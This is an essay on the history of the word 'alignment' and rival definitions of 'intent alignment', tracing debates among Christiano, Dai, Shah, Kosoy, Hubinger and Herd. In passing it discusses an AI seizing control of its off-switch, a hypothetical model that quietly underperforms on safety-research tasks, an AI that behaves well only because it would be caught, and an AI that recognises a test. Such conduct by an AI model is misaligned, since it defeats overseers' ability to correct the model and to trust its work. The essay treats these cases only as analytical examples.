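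Shah asked whether everything now depended on the prior, and whether the prior could play the same role in intent alignment. Kosoy agreed that it could, but thought this showed how little the motive contributed. One can define "true reward" as whatever the user truly wants and build an agent that maximizes its best estimate of that reward. Such an agent is aligned by definition, and any harm it does counts as an innocent mistake. But unless its designers also give it sound assumptions about what people want, it could do anything. This is a strong argument against relying on the definition alone. Christiano's requirement that an aligned AI should try to find out what its operator wants does not fully answer it, since an AI with bad assumptions will misread whatever it finds out.

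A regret bound would also have to address safety indirectly. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives the example of an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch. If doing so would earn a poor score, a proof that the AI will score well implies that it will leave the switch alone. The essay expresses skepticism about this kind of argument and a preference for addressing such problems directly in the algorithm's design. The proof also requires the AI to model its user accurately. If the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound may guarantee nothing, even though the AI is already powerful enough to do catastrophic damage.

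Shah doubted that proofs about messy real environments could rest on realistic assumptions. He gave the example of engineers who prove that a bridge can withstand wind and traffic but have never thought of resonance, in which small, well-timed pushes build up into a large swing. Kosoy replied that they would not need to think of it, because resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof that covered all forces of realistic size and timing would also cover resonance. Her reply is right about bridges, because physicists know the equations that govern them, but no one has equations of comparable quality for a human user.

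### The coin example

Shah also argued that an imperfect method could be better even if perfect guarantees were possible. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin 21 times out of sight, and you must say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can try to build one of two machines. The first is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. The second reports every flip perfectly, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

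The perfect machine, if it exists, always gives the right answer. Otherwise you have to guess, so your overall chance of being right is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The easy machine has about a 19% chance of making at least one error, but most errors don't change which side has the majority. They matter mainly when the split is 11–10, which happens about a third of the time. Errors reverse the majority in about 9.5% of those cases, which lowers the machine's overall accuracy by roughly 3.2 percentage points. Wider splits add little to this loss, so the easy machine identifies the majority correctly about 97% of the time. To beat it, the perfect machine would need a better than 93% chance of being ready.

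In the analogy, the easy machine stands for work on motives, which Shah thought would deal with a large share of the possible failures and looked especially easy to make progress on. The perfect machine stands for provable safety. He warned that the example illustrated only this trade-off.

The easy machine does well because its errors are random and independent, so they often do no harm or cancel out. An opponent who could choose the errors, as Beta can, would need to alter only one report in an 11–10 split. Shah's argument is therefore much stronger against accidental mistakes than against mistakes selected for their effect, including those selected by a search for plans that exploit a flaw in the AI's picture of its user.

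Kosoy was not convinced that work on motives was a well-defined option. She listed 14 features of her own alignment scheme, such as ways of handling inconsistent answers or a user whose preferences change, and said she could not tell which ones intent alignment required. Shah replied that some were methods rather than features, and that an AI with the right motive should have most of the others, though not in every possible situation.

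### Evidence from recent models

Shah thought the deep learning systems of 2018 were too weak for it to make sense to talk about their motives. Today's models can do skilled work for long stretches, so researchers can run experiments to try to tell whether a model that fails at a task is unwilling or unable to do it.

One method is to compare a model's work on matched tasks. Suppose researchers give a model two sets of coding tasks, one framed as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable, and the model completes 10% of the first set and 16% of the second. If the tasks are equally hard, a lack of skill should lower both scores equally, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the stated purpose. If a second model showed no gap on the same tasks, it would be less likely that the safety versions were harder.

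Matching measures the framing's average effect but cannot identify the cause of any one failure. Out of 100 items, the model in this example fails 90 under the safety framing and would have failed about 84 without it. If the framing never improves the model's work, it causes about 6 of the 90 failures, or one in 15. Someone reading a single failed attempt would therefore have little reason to suspect any cause other than the item's difficulty.

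Such a result would also leave the model's motive uncertain. The model might object to the work and do it badly without saying so, which is closer to Christiano's secret plotter than to his assistant who misunderstands. But it could also have learned to work less well on certain subjects without any plan to deceive. Either way, the same model would do better work for the same developer under one description of the task than under another, which would fit Dai's conclusion about situations better than a simple verdict on the model.

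Another approach is to run a model many times on the same problem and see whether its errors repeat. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 14 every time, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias (it is consistent), while the second's is all variance (it changes from run to run). A model with a fixed wrong aim should make consistent errors.

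In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic used this distinction to measure how incoherent models' errors are. When a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than usual on a problem, its errors became much more incoherent. Giving it a larger reasoning budget made them only slightly more coherent. Combining several attempts also reduced the incoherence, as the theory predicts, because random errors partly cancel. This may be impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible, such as sending money, because it can't repeat the action and average the results.

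Errors that vary at random are hard to blame on a single hidden goal. Consistent errors are harder to interpret, because a false belief produces them as reliably as a bad motive does. An assistant that always buys apples may not care what the family wants, or may wrongly believe they want apples. A researcher could tell it that the family prefers oranges and see whether it switches. However, an AI that recognized the test might switch whatever its motive.

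## What "alignment" has been used to mean, before and after 2018

Much of the debate over Christiano's definition was about whether he should have used the word "alignment" for it. At first he wrote about "the control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Christiano's *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016) uses the three words for increasingly specific problems. "Control" then meant getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, which is close to what he later called alignment. "Alignment" meant building systems that share human values, which included working out what those values are.

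Christiano switched from "control" to "AI alignment" in 2017, after an email discussion with several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Rob Bensinger objected to "control" and suggested "AI alignment" for what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem. A principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to another party whose aims may differ from their own. In Bostrom's first problem, the sponsors of an AI project delegate to its developers, and in the second, the developers delegate to the AI. Christiano reasoned that the second problem is solved if the AI is trying to do what its principal wants. He later suspected that he had misunderstood Bensinger.

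The 2018 post treats alignment as only one approach to the control problem, but the email discussion had produced a compromise definition that also covered the other approaches, which are to fix the incentives of an AI that is not trying to do what people want or to limit the damage it does. Christiano said in the comments that he should have updated the post along these lines before the Alignment Forum republished it. "Control" has since come back as a separate term. *Don't call it AI alignment* uses "AI control" for technical methods that keep people able to control AI systems or that restrict what the systems can do.

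### The broad definition and the question of who came first

MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given the word a much wider meaning on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines it as the research topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". This definition covers even the debate over how quickly an AI's abilities might grow. Yudkowsky chose a word that suggests pointing something in a direction, as engineers must point a rocket once they have built it. He thought "AI safety" made the work sound optional. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up, and in his view getting good outcomes should likewise be part of building an advanced AI.

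Dai argued that MIRI had used the word in this sense first, so that sense should have priority. MIRI had previously used the term "Friendly AI", which included the problem of understanding human values better, and it seemed to have adopted "alignment" as an exact synonym. Christiano answered that MIRI's first use was narrower. A MIRI research agenda, online by January 2015, called a system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he considered practically equivalent to his definition.

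Before Christiano's 2018 post, the field of alignment had a broad definition, but the adjective "aligned" often had a narrower meaning. The Arbital page that defined the field broadly dates from March 2015 and reached its final form in January 2017, more than a year before the post. An earlier agenda had used "aligned" to describe a system's goals, and MIRI's researchers often wrote that way afterward. Taylor (2016) refers to techniques for aligning machine learning systems "with their designers' intentions", and MIRI's director said a talk at Google was about aligning AI with "operators' goals".

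Dai disagreed that the 2015 wording matched Christiano's. He thought "reliably" suggested a de re reading, since most people would say an assistant who correctly brings oranges pursues beneficial goals more reliably than one who wrongly brings apples. Christiano replied that nobody could require an AI to avoid every harmful subgoal, because that would take perfect knowledge.

His stronger objection was that the broad definition excludes almost nothing. An AI that predicts the world better will usually produce better outcomes, so he asked whether work on prediction counted as alignment. If it did, the term would no longer distinguish alignment from making AI more capable. Dai thought some kinds of prediction should count, especially where errors could be catastrophic. He proposed including problems that AI makes much worse and problems that AI design might be the best way to solve, even if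 AI did not cause them. This keeps value corruption in the field and leaves out problems that have nothing to do with AI. But the definition is still very broad, because better AI might be the best way to solve many problems, including ones in medicine and physics.

### Attempts to agree on names

Dai suggested keeping "AI alignment" for the whole field and using "AI motivation", based on Shah's division, for the narrower problem. Christiano objected that most people who wrote "alignment" already meant the narrower problem and would have to switch terms. He also thought "AI motivation" sounded like the study of AI motives, when the task was to engineer helpful ones, and that people would think the term treated machines too much like humans.

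Christiano was more willing to call his own problem "value alignment". People usually gave that term a de re reading, but he could add "de dicto" when he needed to be precise. Dai accepted this as long as Christiano leaned toward adding the qualifier. Dai worried that someone might write that they were cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, and that a reader who knew MIRI's definition would conclude that the whole problem of making AI turn out well looked manageable.

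Christiano also proposed "beneficial AI" for the whole field and "AI alignment" for his part of it. Dai thought this was the best option on the merits and would have accepted it if everyone could switch together, but Christiano doubted that MIRI would switch. Bensinger had wanted a term that kept attention on engineering and did not draw researchers into debates about bad actors or ordinary moral philosophy, and "beneficial AI" encouraged both kinds of debate. Christiano pointed out that the broad definition of "alignment" also includes moral philosophy.

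None of these proposals won general agreement, and Christiano was not always consistent. *AI alignment topics*, his undated list of research he wanted to fund, defines alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests" and includes the topic of how to define the right behavior for an AI. In the 2018 post, he says that his problem needs a name, but that he has no strong view on whether the name should be "alignment".

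"Intent alignment" was the name that lasted. Christiano used it in a 2019 talk, and when Filan asked him in 2021 what alignment was, he first said "alignment" and then specified "intent alignment". The narrower sense also spread under the word "alignment" alone. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* explains alignment as "trying to actually help its operator" and refers readers to the 2018 post.

### The 2019 tree and the alignment tax

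Christiano gave the 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. His main slide divided the problem of making AI go well into a tree of smaller problems. Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, lists the first branches as making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world.

The tree gives Dai's concerns a clearer place than the 2018 post did. Mistakes by a well-meaning AI that corrupt someone's values would presumably come under competence, while changes in people's values that result from AI changing their society would come under coping with effects. Both now appear beside alignment as parts of the same larger task. The tree does not show how much effort each branch deserves, and Shah still put motives first.

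The tree also includes the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* defines as the extra cost of making an aligned AI rather than an unaligned one. If a company can build an unaligned AI for 100 million euros and an equally useful aligned one for 120 million, the tax is 20 million euros. A company in a close race might not want to pay it.

Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. To get every company to pay it, governments could require them to build the aligned version, or the companies could agree among themselves to do so. Researchers could reduce the tax to 5 million by finding a training method that lowers the cost of the aligned version to 105 million, which would also make any such agreement easier to keep. They could also work more on kinds of AI that are easier to align.

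Shah noticed that the slide applied the tax only to alignment. Companies want competent AI anyway, so competence carries no such tax. He suspected that coping with AI's effects would also require extra work, and that Christiano had left this out for lack of space. He also pointed out that better coordination helps with both alignment and coping with AI's effects. The controversy over whether to publish GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text and practice in deciding together when to hold a model back.

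### Hubinger's different "intent alignment"

The new name soon had a second definition. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger tried to arrange the field's terms so that solving the parts of a problem would guarantee solving the whole. He started from results, calling an agent "impact aligned" if it does not take actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

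Hubinger then defined intent alignment in terms of the agent's "behavioral objective", which is what an ideal observer of its behavior would infer it is optimizing for. An agent is intent aligned if the best possible way of pursuing that objective would be impact aligned. It is "capability robust" if it pursues the objective well even in unfamiliar circumstances. In his scheme, an agent with both properties is impact aligned.

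Suppose an operator wants to poison a business rival, would still want to after careful reflection, and has an AI that is trying to help. Christiano would call this AI aligned with its operator, because his definition does not require the operator's goals to be good. The AI is not intent aligned under Hubinger's definition, because pursuing its objective perfectly would mean killing someone, which people in general would judge to be bad. A machine whose only objective is to sit still does nothing dangerous, so it could pass Hubinger's test, but it would fail Christiano's because it is not trying to do what its operator wants.

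Readers of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* found other difficulties. One asked about a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. A weak robot would just make good moves, but a powerful one might drug its opponent's tea, so whether the goal counts as aligned could depend on the robot's power. Hubinger revised his wording to refer to the best possible policy for the objective. Under this wording, a goal is judged by what an agent would do if it pursued the goal without mistakes.

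Another reader considered a well-meaning AI researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous AI. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned agent can make this kind of error. Hubinger's scheme implies that the researcher must lack capability robustness, since the result was catastrophic despite a good objective. The reader could not see in what sense the researcher lacked it, because Hubinger had not said how well an agent must perform to count as robust. His scheme therefore needs the same boundary between bad aims and mistakes that Dai had asked Christiano for.

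### "Outcome alignment" and the 2023 argument

Some researchers wanted a name for the broad sense of alignment to match "intent alignment". In an Alignment Forum discussion, one of them contrasted intent alignment, in which the AI's intentions match what is good, with "outcome alignment", in which its effects match what is good. He thought intent alignment was the cleaner idea, but that outcome alignment was closer to what people care about.

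He also saw that outcome alignment is open to Christiano's old objection about capabilities. To get around it, he suggested classifying research as mostly about capability if it lets an AI achieve things that take more thought, and as mostly about alignment if it makes the results more desirable at a given level of difficulty. An AI that learns to plan a family's spending for a whole year instead of only a week has become more capable. If it learns to choose, from two equally complicated yearly plans, the one the family would prefer, it has become better aligned. Many real improvements would do both, so the test is better for classifying the effects of research than for classifying research projects.

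Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the new names, "intent" and "outcome", separate trying from succeeding but leave open whether the AI's target is what a person asks for or that person's true goals. An AI might intend to pursue either target, and in each case it might succeed or fail.

In 2023, Dai blamed the 2018 post for much of the confusion. He thought Christiano had, probably unintentionally, given a narrower meaning to a word that already had a broader one, and he wanted the field to return to the broader meaning. Where that might be too confusing, he suggested "AI x-safety", short for safety from existential risks. He conceded that this term had a problem too, since existential risks include futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential.

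Christiano repeated that MIRI had also used the narrower sense, and he called the broad definition "extremely bad". He argued that nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it turn out well, so under it nearly everyone could claim to be doing alignment, including people who make AI more capable or share its benefits more fairly. He said he had not realized anyone took the definition seriously, and that anyone who did could hardly complain when others stretched the word further.

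Christiano was right that the broad definition makes a poor label for a research specialty. Dai had a different complaint, that readers would mistake a claim about one part of the problem for a claim about all of it. The term "intent alignment" prevents this misunderstanding when writers use it in full.

A separate exchange was about whether "alignment" naturally refers to motives. One researcher found it absurd to call an AI aligned if it wanted to murder everyone and held back only because it would be caught. A defender of the broad sense replied that people call two countries aligned when they act together, even if neither cares much about the other, and that engineers align parts that have no goals. He said MIRI had moved away from "Friendly AI" partly because it wanted a more neutral term that did not suggest the problem was only about giving AI good values. He had given up on a uniform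 definition and asked only that people say which sense they meant.

### Following one person's wishes

The meaning of "intent alignment" has since shifted again. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Seth Herd uses "personal intent alignment", which he often shortens to "intent alignment", for an AI that follows the instructions or short-term wishes of a particular person or group. He contrasts it with value alignment, in which an AI acts independently on values close enough to humanity's. He reads Hubinger's definition very broadly and places both inside it.

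Christiano used "what the operator wants" in an idealized sense. Suppose a company's founder, furious late at night, tells an AI to send her resignation letter and insists when it asks whether she is sure. An AI that follows her short-term wishes would send it, but one that tries to do what she would want after considering what she had missed might wait until morning.

Herd grants that value alignment would be better if anyone could achieve it, but he argues for personal intent alignment because it does not have to be right the first time. An AI that roughly follows instructions can also follow an instruction to explain its goals, to check before acting, or to shut down so that its developers can correct it. Developers may not get that chance with an AI that acts independently on slightly wrong values. Herd also expects the people who run AI projects to choose personal intent alignment whether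 or not it is wise, because they would rather have an AI that obeys them than one that serves an average of everybody's values. He thinks the two senses of "alignment" explain part of the disagreement over how hard it is, since optimists tend to have instruction-following in mind while their critics answer with arguments about values.

One critic argues that this target is incoherent, because people, and companies even more so, have no single consistent intent for an AI to follow. Every instruction is ambiguous, and so is every clarification, so at some point the AI must stop asking and use its own judgment about what its developers would endorse. It must also settle conflicts between instructions and refuse requests that the developers would regret. The critic imagines a disgruntled programmer who takes over the official channel for instructions. If the AI obeys, it does not really care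 what its developers intend. If it ignores the programmer, it must be judging their intent in some other way, which they may not be able to inspect.

The critic concluded that such an AI would either fail or carry out something like its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Herd agreed that aligning an AI with people's long-term intent was more or less incoherent, since people have few long-term intentions, but thought their short-term intent was clear enough to follow. Human employees can follow unclear instructions without a full theory of what their employer wants, partly because their mistakes are usually small and their employer shares most of their assumptions. A very powerful AI might make larger mistakes and share fewer assumptions with the people instructing it.

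Other critics accept that intent alignment is possible but think it is the wrong goal for society. People's intentions conflict, so giving each person an obedient AI may intensify those conflicts. The first people to get one would gain power over everyone else and have good reason to obstruct later attempts to make AI answer to society as a whole. These critics want researchers to first solve the problem of getting AI systems to learn values that people have settled through democratic processes. Herd also worries about leaving "fallible, selfish humans" in charge of intent-aligned systems.

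Solving the problems in that order may not be possible. Herd doubts that anyone could develop a technique for value alignment that others could not also use for personal intent alignment. If he is right, a method for making an AI serve a whole society would also let one person make an AI serve only them. The critics' concern about power would remain, but laws about who may operate the most powerful systems would address it more directly than a different research agenda would.

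### Several definitions in use

Researchers at AI companies have defined alignment in different ways too. Jan Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, asked how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic defined it as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes the same way. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, endorsed Christiano's definition outright.

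| Definition | What must be right | Whose wishes or judgment count |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The outcome of running the AI | Left open, under the word "good" |
| Christiano | The AI's motive | The operator's, idealized |
| Leike and colleagues | The AI's behavior | The user's |
| Askell and colleagues | The AI's ranking of outcomes | Those of the agent it is compared with |
| Hubinger | What the AI's apparent objective would lead to if pursued perfectly | People's in general |
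| Herd | The AI's aim of following instructions | Those of a chosen person or group, in the short term |

The broad definition is still in use. The wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site linked to the Alignment Forum, was last updated in February 2025 and kept the wording of Yudkowsky's *AI alignment*. Bensinger, quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, still thinks "AI alignment" is a good name for the technical side of producing good outcomes. But he calls it imperfect because it clashes with Christiano's "intent alignment" and with "value alignment", a term the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced.

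Others have proposed replacing the word. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* divides alignment into "aimability", which means creating AI that will do what its creator or user intends, and "goalcraft", which means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. By its account, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. Like Christiano's definition, aimability leaves out whether the goal is good, but it requires the AI to do what someone intends, whereas Christiano required it only to try.

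Some writers now use even the term "intent alignment" to refer to behavior. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* defines it as the AI behaving as intended, and adds that companies who call a model aligned mean only that it seems aligned to them. Good behavior in tests is direct evidence of alignment in this sense, at least for situations like those tested, but only indirect evidence of alignment in Christiano's sense.
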